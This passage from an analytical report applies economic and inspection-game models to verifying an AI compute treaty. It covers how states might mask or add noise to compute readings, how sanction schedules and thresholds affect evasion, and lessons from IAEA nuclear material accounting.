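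Masking rises by 60 percent, from 1 unit to 1.6, because the inspector now gives the reading more weight. The inspector still learns much more, since it can add back 1.6 units as easily as 1. A perfect instrument would raise masking further, to *s*/*c* = 2 units.

Raw readings can mislead anyone who overlooks that the state pushes the reading down further when the instrument improves. With no measurement error, a state with 12 units of prohibited computing would produce a reading of 11 under the original instrument and 10.4 under the better one. An official who compared the two readings might conclude that the program had shrunk, even though the inspector's estimate would have risen from 11 to 11.6, closer to the true 12.

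Accurate estimates don't show that masking has stopped, either, because the observer reaches them by allowing for it. Stein makes a similar point about share prices, which tend to rise when firms announce new investments. Managers who underinvest by insisting on excessive returns will announce only excellent projects, so investors who allow for this should welcome the announcements even more. The rise in prices is therefore not evidence that managers have no reason to underinvest, as the economist Michael Jensen took it to be.

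Since the estimate is right on average, the average sanction is 20 whether or not states mask, and the state loses a further 1.28 by masking. If the cost parameter doubled (*c* = 2), the state would mask 0.8 units and spend only 0.64. In this model, even a state that is cheating would therefore benefit from a rule that makes interference with monitoring harder, provided the inspector knows about the change. A promise not to mask would not be credible, because with the better instrument, if the inspector believed the promise, the state could save 2.56 in sanctions by spending 1.28 on masking.

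### A violator that knows the size of its program

The worker in Holmström's model doesn't know his own ability, but a violator presumably knows roughly how much prohibited training it is running. A state with a large program might seem likely to mask more than a state with a small one, in which case the inspector could no longer correct both readings by adding the same amount.

In this model, a violator chooses the same amount of masking whether or not it knows the size of its program, *θ*. Because the inspector's formula is linear, another unit of masking reduces the expected sanction by *sλ* whether the program is 8 units or 12. The marginal cost of masking, *ca*, doesn't depend on the program's size either. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) uses a similar setup, in which a person incurs a cost to boost a baseline that he "may or may not know."

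This result requires that the sanction be proportional to the estimate and that masking cost the same for programs of every size. If larger programs are instead easier to mask, with cost *ca*²/(2*θ*/10), the cost is unchanged for a program of 10 units, halved for one of 20 and doubled for one of 5. Each state then masks a fixed share of its program, about 18 percent with the better instrument. This brings the readings of large and small programs closer together but leaves the measurement error unchanged. The inspector can calculate the share and scale the readings back up, but doing so also enlarges the error. The inspector's remaining variance is 1.08 instead of 0.80, even though it knows everything about the state except *θ* and the error.

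If larger programs are harder to mask, the opposite happens. Masking lowers the readings of small programs most, so the readings spread out and the inspector learns more than it would without masking. Which case is more realistic depends on the method of concealment. A bigger program has more activity to hide, but the state running it may also have more lawful computing to hide it in.

### Several readings in a row

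Most treaties would provide for more than one reading. In Holmström's model, a worker whose ability never changes puts in less effort as his career goes on, because employers have already formed a firm estimate of his ability. If ability keeps changing, employers have to keep learning about it, so the incentive to put in effort lasts.

The treaty model gives the same pattern. Suppose that the program stays the same size for three months, the error variance is 4, and the inspector imposes a sanction after each monthly reading based on all readings so far. Each unit masked in the first month lowers the first estimate by 1/2 of a unit, the second by 1/3 and the third by 1/4. The state therefore masks 2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 2.17 units in the first month, 1.17 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Readings rise by 1.67 units over the three months although the program hasn't grown. An inspector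 that applied the one-month correction of 1 unit throughout would on average underestimate the program in every month, by 0.58 units in the first and 0.21 in the third.

These calculations are easy because only the inspector is learning. If the state also had to guess what the inspector had concluded, for example because it couldn't see the readings, each side would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) gives the first exact solution for a broad class of such games, in which costs are quadratic and a finite number of players act continuously. The solution includes a term, the "information wedge," for a player's marginal gain from shifting opponents' beliefs. In the one-month treaty model, the corresponding quantity is just *sλ*.

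### When the inspector does not know what masking costs

The inspector's correction depends on *s*, *λ* and *c*. The inspector chooses its instrument and may set the sanction, but the cost of masking, *c*, depends on the state's engineers, its secrecy laws and how much customer revenue it is willing to lose. If the inspector has to guess at *c*, it can only add back the average amount of masking. States that find masking easy will then look better than they should, and states that find it hard will look worse.

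Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) analyzed this problem for company earnings, and Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) sets out their algebra. A manager inflates a report, and investors do not know how much he wants a high share price. The bias equals that desire, divided by the cost of bias and multiplied by the weight investors put on the report. Since only the ratio of desire to cost matters, the same equations apply when investors know the desire but not the cost.

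For the treaty, let *g* = 1/*c* stand for the ease of masking, which the state knows and the inspector doesn't. It is independent of *θ* and has an average of 1. If the inspector puts a weight *β* on the reading, a state masks *sβg*. The variation in *g* then works like additional measurement error with a variance of *s*²*β*²var(*g*). (Strategic noise would also add variance, but here the state isn't trying to be unpredictable.) The best weight for the inspector is

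*β* = var(*θ*) / (var(*θ*) + var(*ε*) + *s*²*β*²var(*g*)).

*β* appears on both sides because the inspector's trust in the reading determines how much states distort it. The equation is a cubic with exactly one solution. If *g* isn't normally distributed, the solution gives the best straight-line rule, but a curved rule might do slightly better.

With var(*θ*) = 4, var(*ε*) = 1 and var(*g*) = 0.25, the results are:

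| Sanction per unit (*s*) | Weight on the reading (*β*) | Average masking | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 2.46 | 1.54 |

If the inspector knew *c*, the weight would be 0.80 and the remaining variance 0.80 in every row. A larger sanction would lead to more masking, but the inspector would add the full amount back to the reading. When *c* is unknown, a larger sanction widens the difference in masking between good and bad concealers, which makes the evidence less informative.

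Suppose two states each have 12 units of prohibited computing and face a sanction of 2 per unit. Masking is easy for the first (*g* = 1.5) and hard for the second (*g* = 0.5). The first masks 2.17 units and the second masks 0.72, but the inspector adds back 1.45 for both. Apart from measurement error, the inspector estimates the first state's program at 10.9 units and the second's at 12.0. The first state's sanction is therefore 2.1 smaller, even though both states committed the same violation.

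*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that this is a general problem. In its model, people differ in their "natural action," what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability," how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. The slides for their later paper, *Improving Information*, define gaming ability broadly enough to include private gain and willingness to cheat as well as skill. By that definition, a government's scruples would confuse the inspector in the same way as its engineers' competence.

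*Muddled Information* also finds that showing a person's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If a second country saw the inspector's readings and imposed an equal sanction, *s* would rise from 2 to 4, increasing the first country's remaining variance from 1.10 to 1.54. Treaty designers usually consider shared data a benefit, and it may still be one if the second country contributes independent evidence or makes the total sanction large enough to deter cheating. The model takes the amount of cheating as fixed, so it captures only the loss of information.

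A better instrument helps less than one might hope. With a sanction of 4, an instrument with no error at all would still leave a variance of 1.27, which is more than the imperfect instrument leaves with a sanction of 2. Learning the state's masking cost would reduce the variance to 0.80 without any change to the instrument. With a sanction of 2 the ranking reverses, because the perfect instrument then leaves only 0.61. So the higher the stakes, the more it is worth studying how states could hide training and what it would cost them, compared with measuring their computing more exactly. (An inspector that could commit to a rule would gain by putting even less weight on the reading than *β*.)

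The inspector's ignorance does not help most violators either. On average over programs of all sizes, a state is better off in a world with masking only if *g* is above 2, meaning it can mask at less than half the typical cost. Nguyen gives the equivalent condition for managers. If *g* is roughly normal with these figures, only about 2 percent of states are above 2. The rest spend more on masking than they save in sanctions, because the inspector assumes they mask about as much as everyone else.

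### When the response is yes or no

So far the sanction has grown smoothly with the inspector's estimate. States have a different incentive when the inspector must either accuse or stay silent. In the data center example, the inspector accuses at readings above 4, and the standard deviation of the error is 2. A little masking then matters most to a state whose reading would otherwise be around 4. It matters about 90 times less to a state with a program of 10 units, which the inspector would almost certainly accuse anyway. How much a state masks now depends on *θ*, so the inspector can't undo the masking by adding a constant.

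If masking requires few enough resources, a violator may produce the same reading as a compliant state, which economists call pooling. Rasmusen's entry model shows why pooling is so durable when the response is yes-or-no. Suppose that each firm has costs of 10, and that two firms sharing a market would each earn revenue of 12 if the market is large and 8 if it is small. Only a large market can support both. A firm on its own earns twice as much revenue, 24 in a large market and 16 in a small one.

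An established firm in a large market can hold its revenue down to 16 for one period, which costs it 8. If this keeps the rival out, the firm earns 24 instead of 12 in the next period, which more than makes up for the loss. The rival sees revenue of 16 whether the market is small or large, so it learns nothing about the market's size. It stays out if it already believed a small market was at least as likely as a large one. Rasmusen finds that, in general, this equilibrium requires that a monopoly be valuable enough to justify the sacrifice and that a small market be likely enough to keep an uninformed rival out.

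In most signaling models, pooling is fragile because the type that the observer would favor has a strong reason to distinguish itself. A talented student lumped together with mediocre ones gets a mediocre wage and will pay for a degree to prove the difference. But a firm in a small market loses nothing if its rival can't tell how big the market is, since the rival stays out either way. Similarly, a compliant state has no reason to prove its innocence to an inspector that isn't going to accuse it. If sanctions were proportional to suspicion, any doubt would bring sanctions on the compliant state, and it might well volunteer for a more intrusive inspection.

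A treaty example, which is not Rasmusen's, shows this outcome. Suppose that a tenth of states are violators, that compliant states always produce a low reading, and that violators produce a high one unless they mask completely. Masking lowers a state's payoff by 4, and being accused lowers it by 10. An inspector that accuses only if guilt is more likely than not will not accuse after a low reading, even if it knows that every violator masks. All violators therefore mask, every reading is low, and the inspector never accuses anyone.

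The result is different for a nervous inspector like the one in O'Neill's second example, which accuses when the chance of guilt is above 1 in 11. If all violators masked, the chance of guilt after a low reading would be 1 in 10 and the inspector would accuse everybody. Masking would then be pointless, but if nobody masked, a low reading would prove innocence and masking would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, violators mask 90 percent of the time, which makes the chance of guilt after a low reading exactly 1 in 11. The inspector accuses after 60 percent of low readings, so a violator that masks loses 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, the same as one that doesn't mask.

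Violators gain nothing from being able to mask, since they would also lose 10 if masking were impossible. Compliant states lose an average of 6 that they would otherwise have kept. Rasmusen similarly finds that the possibility of jamming raises the established firm's profits when an uninformed rival would stay out, but lowers them when the rival is suspicious enough to enter some of the time.

A compliant state in this position would accept a loss of up to 6 in exchange for an inspection that no violator could pass. Like the small-market firm that proves it isn't jamming, the state needs an act that the other type wouldn't copy. Rasmusen shows that if the other type could always copy the act, nobody would attempt it and jamming would continue however much was at stake. An offer to open data centers therefore reassures the inspector only if the visit could reveal prohibited training.

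The inspector may also be able to wait for more evidence before deciding. *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) models a decision maker who watches a noisy signal and chooses when to take an irreversible step. An interested party knows the truth and can push the signal in its favor at a cost. If that party is patient enough, it pushes as hard as it can whether the truth is good or bad for it. This is pooling in actions, but the decision maker still gradually learns the truth from the signal, which depends on both the truth and the pushing.

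If the decision maker is very patient and the other party isn't, the manipulation stops. The decision maker waits until almost no doubt remains, and the other party isn't willing to keep manipulating the readings for as long as it would take to change the decision maker's mind. This suggests that a treaty inspector can discourage masking by refusing to clear anyone quickly. But in this model the decision maker's only loss from waiting is that it acts later, whereas a training run may finish while the inspector is still collecting readings.

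### Assumptions that may not fit states

The linear model assumes an inspector who already believes there is some prohibited computing and wants to know how much. With an average of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2, a program of zero is practically impossible. If compliance were a real possibility, the model would predict that compliant states spend resources to push their readings below zero, because its sanction keeps falling with the estimate, whereas real sanctions stop at zero. The model therefore fits a dispute over the size of a known program better than a search for a hidden one, for which the yes-or-no model is more natural.

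A more serious difficulty is that the inspector has to know how much masking to expect. Stein's investors can learn how much managers borrow by watching many firms over many years. An AI treaty would have few parties and perhaps no confirmed violations to learn from. Suppose the inspector in the linear model is confident that *c* is 1 when it is 0.5. With the better instrument and a sanction of 2, the state masks 3.2 units, the inspector adds back 1.6, and its estimate is too low by 1.28 units on average. Unlike the inspector that knows it is uncertain about *c*, this one sees no reason to trust the reading less.

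Masking is probably also easier for larger programs, because a government that plans a large violation has more reason to invest in concealment beforehand. If the correlation between ease of masking and program size is one half, the remaining variance at a sanction of 2 rises from 1.10 to 1.46, because the biggest programs tend to be the best concealed. The best weight on the reading also rises, from 0.72 to 0.79, so a high weight doesn't always mean the evidence is good. The weight rises because concealment compresses the differences between readings, so a given difference in readings corresponds to a larger difference between programs.

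The smooth cost curve is doubtful too. A state might have to build a separate facility before it could hide anything, after which hiding more would be cheap. It would then mask either nothing or a great deal, and a small increase in the sanction or in the instrument's precision could make it switch from one to the other. Inspectors could also see some forms of masking directly. Stein's argument covers only spending that outsiders can't tell apart from ordinary operating costs, and he expects managers not to distort easily observed investments, such as new factories. A violator would likewise avoid visible forms of masking, so the relevant *c* is the cost of the cheapest method that stays hidden.

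These models treat the state as a single decision maker that weighs the cost of masking against the sanction. But the agency running a secret program might worry more about exposure than the rest of the government does, and it might not bear the loss of customer revenue that masking causes. Its effective *s* would then be higher and its effective *c* lower than the national figures, so an inspector that relied on the national figures would add too little back to the reading.

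## Modelling a state that makes the reading noisier

An inspector who works out how much a state has masked can add that amount back to the reading, but this correction doesn't work for strategic noise because the average reading is already right. For example, if a state has 5 units of prohibited computing and its monthly readings swing between 1 and 9, they still average 5 over many months, but any one reading can be off by as much as 4 units.

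In the linear treaty model, the state gains nothing from hidden noise. The sanction rises linearly with the reading, so noise that raises the reading increases the sanction by as much as noise that lowers it equally would reduce it. Noise that the inspector knows about does help the state indirectly, because the inspector then relies less on the reading and the state spends less on masking. Hidden noise can benefit the state only if the sanction is nonlinear in the reading.

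### Why a state would gamble

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) models an employer who pays an agent according to output. The agent works, privately sees how much he has produced, and can then gamble with it at no cost, choosing any gamble whose average outcome equals what he produced. The employer sees only the final output.

The agent gambles wherever a gain in output would raise his pay by more than an equal loss would lower it. Suppose he gets a bonus of 10 for producing 10 units and nothing for producing less. If he has produced 5 units, he gets no bonus, but if he gambles them on an even chance of ending with 10 or 0, his bonus averages 5.

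A state under a treaty wants a low reading rather than a high one, so the graph is reversed. We leave out measurement error for now and assume that the inspector accuses the state at any reading above 4, that the state loses 10 if accused, and that readings can't exceed 9. A state with 5 units of prohibited computing would have a reading of 5 and lose 10 for certain. If its reading were instead 4 with probability 4/5 and 9 with probability 1/5, the average reading would still be 5, but the state would lose only 2 on average.

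The state's payoff, plotted against its true reading, is 0 up to a reading of 4, then drops to −10 and stays there up to 9. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would follow it as far as 4 and then slope straight down to −10 at 9. Economists call the line the string traces the concave closure of the payoff. By gambling between readings of 4 and 9, the state can get an expected payoff anywhere on that slope, but no gamble can take it higher.

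An inspector that announces this cliff therefore in effect imposes a graded sanction of 2 for each unit above 4, and also gets spoiled readings. If it announced the graded sanction instead, states would lose the same amount on average and have no reason to gamble. Barron and colleagues prove more generally that an employer can replace any contract that causes gambling with one that doesn't, and do at least as well. If the agent doesn't mind risk and the employer can take only a limited amount from him, a linear contract is best. If he dislikes risk, the best contract may bend downward in places.

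In treaties too, gambling depends on the shape of the sanction schedule. But a straight-line schedule need not be the best one, because an employer wants effort for as little pay as possible, while an inspector doesn't pay for compliance.

Deterrence also depends on how far the readings can swing. If they could go as high as 14, the string would run from 4 to 14, and each extra unit of violation would raise the expected sanction by 1 instead of 2. A state that gained 1.5 per unit would then cheat, although before it would have stopped at 4. A higher maximum sanction would restore deterrence, but any real sanction has a limit. Barron and colleagues find something similar for the employer: as the agent's worst possible output gets worse, motivating him gets more expensive, and the effort worth paying for eventually falls to zero.

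The state doesn't need a random device, either. In another version of the model, the agent can't gamble but can choose when his output appears, and the results are identical as long as the same pay rule applies at every moment. Studies have found that salespeople bunched their sales when their bonuses rose steeply. A monthly threshold has the same weakness, since four months at 4 units and one at 9 also average 5. An inspector can remove this weakness by judging the total over a longer period.

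### When noise costs something

Real noise usually has a cost, because erratic use of chips leaves some of them idle and delays customers' jobs. Barron and colleagues let the agent's cost grow with the spread of the gamble. In the simplest case, it is proportional to the variance.

Applying this to the cliff example takes a short derivation. Let *k* be the cost of one unit of variance. A state whose true reading is *m* units above the threshold gambles between the threshold and a point *u* units above it. Its total expected loss is

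10*m*/*u* + *km*(*u* − *m*).

The first term is the average sanction and the second is the cost of the noise. The sum is smallest when *u* = √(10/*k*), whatever the value of *m*. If *k* is 0.4, the upper point is a reading of 9. A state with 5 units then loses 2 in sanctions and 1.6 in noise costs, still much less than 10. If *k* is 1.6, the upper point falls to 6.5 and the state's total loss rises to 6.4. A state with a true reading above 6.5 doesn't gamble, because the noise it would need costs more than it saves in sanctions, so only states just above the threshold use costly noise.

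When gambling is costly, the employer's best contract can also curve upward. A higher cost allows more curvature, and the contract straightens as the cost approaches zero. The equivalent treaty sanction rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a treaty can come closer to an all-or-nothing penalty when erratic behavior is costly.

### Fixed and adjusted thresholds

Measurement error makes the chance of an accusation rise gradually as the violation grows, instead of jumping at the threshold. In the data center example, where the inspector accuses at readings above 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the chance follows an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at a violation of 4 units. Added noise hurts the state when the violation is below 4, because the curve is getting steeper there, and helps it above 4, where the curve flattens.

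If both the error and the added noise follow normal distributions, the hit probability is

Φ((*v* − *t*)/*σ*),

where *v* is the size of the violation, *t* is the threshold, *σ* is the standard deviation of error and noise together, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Variances of independent errors add, so noise with a variance of 12 raises *σ* from 2 to 4.

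At a fixed threshold of 4, that noise lowers the hit probability for a 5-unit violation from 69 to 60 percent. More noise would lower it further, but never below 50 percent. The gamble between 4 and 9 did better because it was lopsided, with frequent small reductions and a rare large increase. If a violator has masked 2 of its 5 units, its average reading is 3, and the same noise raises the hit probability from 31 to 40 percent. So a state that can mask enough to bring its average reading below a fixed threshold would prefer not to add noise.

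The threshold can't stay fixed for long if compliant states' readings become noisier too, because false alarms would multiply. An inspector that wants to hold the false-alarm probability at some rate *α* has to set its threshold at *zσ*, where *z* is the normal cut-off for *α*. For a rate of 2.3 percent, *z* is 2. Substituting *zσ* for *t* gives

hit probability = Φ(*v*/*σ* − *z*).

For a violation of 5 units:

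| *σ* | False alarms, threshold fixed at 4 | Hits, threshold fixed at 4 | Threshold that keeps false alarms at 2.3% | Hits at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 69% | 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 9% | 63% | 6 | 37% |
| 4 | 16% | 60% | 8 | 23% |
| 6 | 25% | 57% | 12 | 12% |
| 10 | 34% | 54% | 20 | 7% |

With the adjusted threshold, every increase in *σ* helps the violator, whatever the size of the violation. The hit probability falls toward *α*, where the inspector would accuse violators no more often than compliant states. This probability depends on *v* and *σ* only through their ratio, so when *σ* doubles, a violation must also double for the inspector to catch it as often. The formula is the same whether *σ* comes from deliberate noise, errors in measuring plutonium or ordinary fluctuations in a large cloud business.

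The inspector can limit the damage by tolerating more false alarms, which makes sense if it fears missed violations more, or by averaging several readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation, so when *σ* is 4 it brings the hit probability back to 69 percent, provided that the violation lasts through all four readings.

Adjusting the rule also helps when the other side can reshape the evidence more freely. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) study computer security systems that must keep false alarms below a fixed rate in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*. If a detector's rule doesn't account for manipulation, its hit probability falls to zero as manipulation becomes free. Resetting the rule to account for manipulation improves detection, though not to the level possible without interference.

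### When noise gives the violator away

The last column of the table assumes that compliant states are as noisy as violators. If only violators add noise, and the inspector knows how steady a compliant state's readings are, the inspector can leave the threshold at 4. A *σ* of 4 then gives a hit probability of 60 percent instead of 23. Noise therefore protects a violator as much as the last column shows only if compliant states are also noisy, or if the inspector can't tell that the state has added noise.

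When violators' readings vary more than those of compliant states, the noise is itself evidence. Suppose that compliant states have an average reading of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while violators have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. A reading of −8 is then nearly eight times as likely to come from a violator, even though violators have higher readings on average. Repeated readings make the difference in spread clearer. An inspector that ignored the average and looked only at the spread of twelve monthly readings would flag about 90 percent of the noisy states, with a false-alarm probability of 2.3 percent. The inspector would still have to find out why the readings had become erratic, since a change in customers could have the same effect. To do that, it needs a record of how much the readings varied before the treaty.

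Compliant parties may also try to look steady. *The Ecology of Risk Taking* (Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser, 2003) models firms that know whether they are good or bad and choose how risky to make their earnings. Investors see the earnings but not the choice. In one example, half the firms are good. A firm that plays safe earns 3 if it is good and 2 if it is bad. A bad firm that gambles earns slightly less on average but has a 19 percent chance of earning 3, and investors who see earnings of 3 put the chance that the firm is good at 84 percent. Including the price its owners can then sell it for, the bad firm is worth 45.24 if it gambles and 42 if it plays safe. The good firm is worth 60.14 if it plays safe and 57.59 if it gambles, so it plays safe.

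The rewards in this model come from investors' beliefs rather than from an employer, and those beliefs follow an S-shaped curve as earnings rise. An inspector's beliefs have the same shape. In the data center example, an inspector with a 10 percent prior and no suspicion of added noise puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 percent after a reading of 0, 42 percent after a reading of 4 and 99 percent after a reading of 8. If a violator's reading would otherwise be 5, the inspector's belief in its guilt would be 72 percent. If the reading were instead equally likely to be 1 or 9, that belief would average 51 percent. For a compliant state with a reading of 0, the same swing of 4 in either direction would raise the average belief from 0.5 to 21 percent. Even if sanctions were proportional to suspicion, the violator would therefore be tempted to add noise, because suspicion does not rise in a straight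 line with the reading.

The pattern depends on the observer's prior beliefs. When only 10 percent of the firms in the example are good, the good ones gamble too, since they need an exceptional result to stand out. When most firms are good and the bad ones are not very different, both kinds avoid gambling. In a treaty that most states obey, a small violator would likewise do best to avoid attention, so strategic noise is more likely to come from large violators or from states the inspector already distrusts.

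Degeorge and colleagues also examined 2,462 firms over 24 years and found that those with higher market values relative to their assets had steadier earnings. This fits the model but is weak evidence of strategic behavior, because investors may pay more for steady earnings.

If investors can see how much risk a firm takes, the firm gains no advantage by gambling. The authors compare this to letting students choose between a precise aptitude test and an imprecise one, where a weak student who picked the imprecise test would give himself away. In an earlier paper, *Hedging and Gambling* (1996), they found that all firms choose the same level of risk when investors can see it. Several such levels are possible, and good firms prefer the lower ones, which reveal more. A treaty could push its parties toward a low level by limiting unexplained variation in their readings.

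### Can states keep to a graded sanction?

The remedy in Barron and colleagues' model is a payment schedule that never curves upward, and they assume that the employer can commit to it. Employees can sue a company that breaks its pay rules, but no court enforces a treaty's schedule of sanctions, so each party has to find it worthwhile to impose or accept them.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studies agreements that rest only on the value of future dealings. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting limit on discretionary bonuses as

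largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*S* − *S*₀),

where *δ* is the weight that the parties put on next period relative to this one, *S* is their joint benefit per period from the relationship, and *S*₀ is what they would get without it. If *δ* is 0.9 and the relationship is worth 1 more per month than ending it, the gap can't exceed 9. Anyone asked to give up more would rather walk away.

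Levin also finds that when effort is hidden, the best self-enforcing contract has just two levels of pay. The range of possible rewards is limited, so the parties create the strongest incentive by putting the whole range at one threshold. The absence of a court thus pushes them toward an all-or-nothing penalty, which can give a state reason to add noise. Levin's agent can't gamble, but if a state could do so freely, and its readings could fall anywhere between 0 and 15, a maximum sanction of 9 would deter no better than a penalty of 0.6 per unit across that range.

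An all-or-nothing rule can be the right choice even when the agent controls risk. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find that the best contract for a fund manager can be a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold. Their manager chooses from a restricted set of risks, whereas the agent in Barron and colleagues' model can choose any gamble with a given average. A treaty modeler therefore has to consider how freely a state could shape its noise before rejecting a threshold rule.

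Ambitious treaties may have little room for graded penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it, but need not be proportional to the violation. In their example, two countries would charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can sustain only about a 37 percent cut. Any violation, even a small one, triggers the full punishment. A treaty near that limit can't reserve its heaviest penalty for the worst violations, because it needs that penalty to deter any profitable cheating.

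Downs and colleagues were answering the "managerial" school of legal scholars and political scientists, who attribute most violations to vague rules or limited capacity and warn that punishing small violations can start a long cycle of retaliation. That warning matters more when readings are noisy, because some apparent violations will be errors. It is also a reason to make the first penalty small.

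The nuclear deal with Iran included an all-or-nothing sanction called snapback. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, its designers wanted to avoid needing consensus among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so a formal complaint by any one party to the deal could start the process. This rule was a form of commitment. The European parties eventually triggered snapback, and all the UN sanctions that the deal had suspended returned at once on September 28, 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025). RUSI's *Snapback*, a commentary from a British defense institute, describes Iran's violations as long-standing by then and reports a dispute over whether the move was legitimate. The delay fits the idea that governments hesitate to use a penalty with no smaller version, but it had other possible causes, including the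 American withdrawal from the deal in 2018.

Smaller penalties have an advantage when the target can quit the treaty. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* argued that Iran would have looked unreasonable if it had abandoned the deal over sanctions on one bank, but less so over sanctions on all its oil. But a milder option can weaken deterrence, as it does in Baliga and colleagues' model. Fred Iklé, who later directed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that detection deters only a state that expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. According to Roberts (2001), Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and to be hard to sustain.

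An independent body can make limited penalties easier to enforce. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) models two countries that can secretly restrict imports from each other. When the countries rely on their own private evidence, they can use only punishments that give each a reason to act on its evidence honestly. If a third party such as the World Trade Organization announces its findings publicly, they can use punishments of any length. The best punishment is then minimal and one-sided if punishments are rarely triggered, but a permanent tariff war if they are triggered often enough. The third party helps most when the evidence is fairly accurate. Strategic noise could therefore undermine graded sanctions as well as detection, because less accurate evidence makes limited penalties harder to sustain.

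## Nuclear material accounting and diversion hidden in measurement error

Readings can be noisy even when nobody adds noise on purpose. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, but some plutonium always sticks to the equipment or ends up in the waste, and the instruments are imprecise. A state that wanted a bomb could try to hide a theft of plutonium among these ordinary errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, calls this diversion. Its inspections have inspired the most detailed models of a violator hiding inside lawful activity.

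### Material unaccounted for

To check a plant's plutonium, an inspector takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock at the end:

MUF = opening stock + net flow − closing stock.

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 145 kg, its MUF is 5 kg. Those 5 kg may be a measurement error, may be somewhere in the plant, or may have left it.

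In plants that keep their material in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure is a problem to investigate, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Plants that process liquids or powders almost never get exactly zero, and some get a negative MUF, which is an apparent gain. If the errors in the three measurements are independent, the variance of MUF is the sum of their variances. The inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold. The formula for the hit probability is the same as for any other noisy reading, with the diverted amount as the violation.

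### The operator's choice and the inspector's

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, model a plant operator, who plays the part of the inspected state, and an inspector. The operator diverts either nothing or one "critical mass," because a smaller amount is useless to it and a larger amount adds nothing. The payoffs are:

| | Operator is honest | Operator diverts |
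|---|---|---|
| No alarm | inspector 0, operator 0 | inspector −1, operator 1 |
| Alarm | inspector −*e*, operator −*h* | inspector −*a*, operator −*b* |

A false alarm is bad for the inspector. Catching a diversion is worse, because safeguards have failed to prevent it, and missing one is worst (0 < *e* < *a* < 1). A justified alarm is worse for the operator than a false one (0 < *h* < *b*).

If the operator were certain to be honest, the inspector would never raise an alarm, so the operator could safely divert. But if the operator were certain to divert, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the operator would be better off honest. In equilibrium, the operator therefore diverts with some probability between 0 and 1. This reasoning requires *h* to be smaller than *b*. When Avenhaus and Zamir later set *h* equal to *b*, a second equilibrium appears. In this equilibrium, which they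 call open conflict, the operator always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm.

They solve the main game by splitting it in two. In one part, the operator has decided to divert and the inspector has settled on a false-alarm probability. The inspector chooses the test that maximizes the hit probability, and the operator chooses the diversion plan that minimizes it. Solving this contest for every false-alarm probability gives an identification curve like O'Neill's, except that it accounts for the operator's best plan.

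The other part selects a point on that curve. The operator must be indifferent between diverting and staying honest, so

*b* × (hit probability) − (1 − hit probability) = *h* × (false-alarm probability).

The only payoffs in this equation are the operator's, yet it determines how often the inspector raises false alarms. How often the operator diverts depends on the inspector's payoffs. As in O'Neill's game, the odds of diversion are *e*/(1 − *a*) divided by the slope of the curve.

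When an inspector becomes more reluctant to raise alarms, the test therefore stays the same and diversion increases. In one set of numerical results, each side loses as much from a justified alarm as from a false one. Raising the inspector's loss from 0.1 to 0.7 increases the probability of diversion from 6 to 58 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at about 15 percent and the detection rate at about 54 percent.

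Harsher penalties can reduce diversion but make undetected diversion more likely. If the inspector loses 0.8 from any alarm, raising the operator's penalty from 0.4 to 2.8 reduces the probability of diversion from 87 to 54 percent. But the hit probability falls from 86 to 30 percent, because fewer hits are enough to keep the operator indifferent when the penalty is harsher. The probability that a diversion occurs and goes undetected therefore rises from 12 to 38 percent, and it is still 35 percent at a penalty of 6.

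The problem disappears if the inspector can commit, as in Weissenberger's model. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that honesty by the operator is part of an equilibrium if the inspector credibly announces its false-alarm probability in advance. Avenhaus and Zamir add that a slightly stricter test makes honesty strictly better for the operator.

### Why the inspector adds up the balances

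Most plants calculate MUF repeatedly. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring that stock raises one MUF, lowers the other by the same amount, and cancels when the two are added.

Suppose every stock and flow has an error variance of 1. Each MUF has a variance of 3, but the sum of two consecutive MUFs has a variance of only 4. If an operator diverts 5 units, half in each period, a test of the sum with a 2.3 percent false-alarm probability has a hit probability of 69 percent, the same as in the data center example. Testing each period separately, with the same overall false-alarm probability, would detect the diversion at most about 40 percent of the time.

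Avenhaus and Zamir show that testing this sum, the cumulative MUF, is the inspector's best response to a strategic operator when measurement errors are normal. The operator gains nothing by shifting the diversion from one period to another, because the test uses only the total. The operator therefore splits the diversion so that no other weighting of the balances would serve the inspector better. If there are two equally precise balances, the operator diverts half the material in each period.

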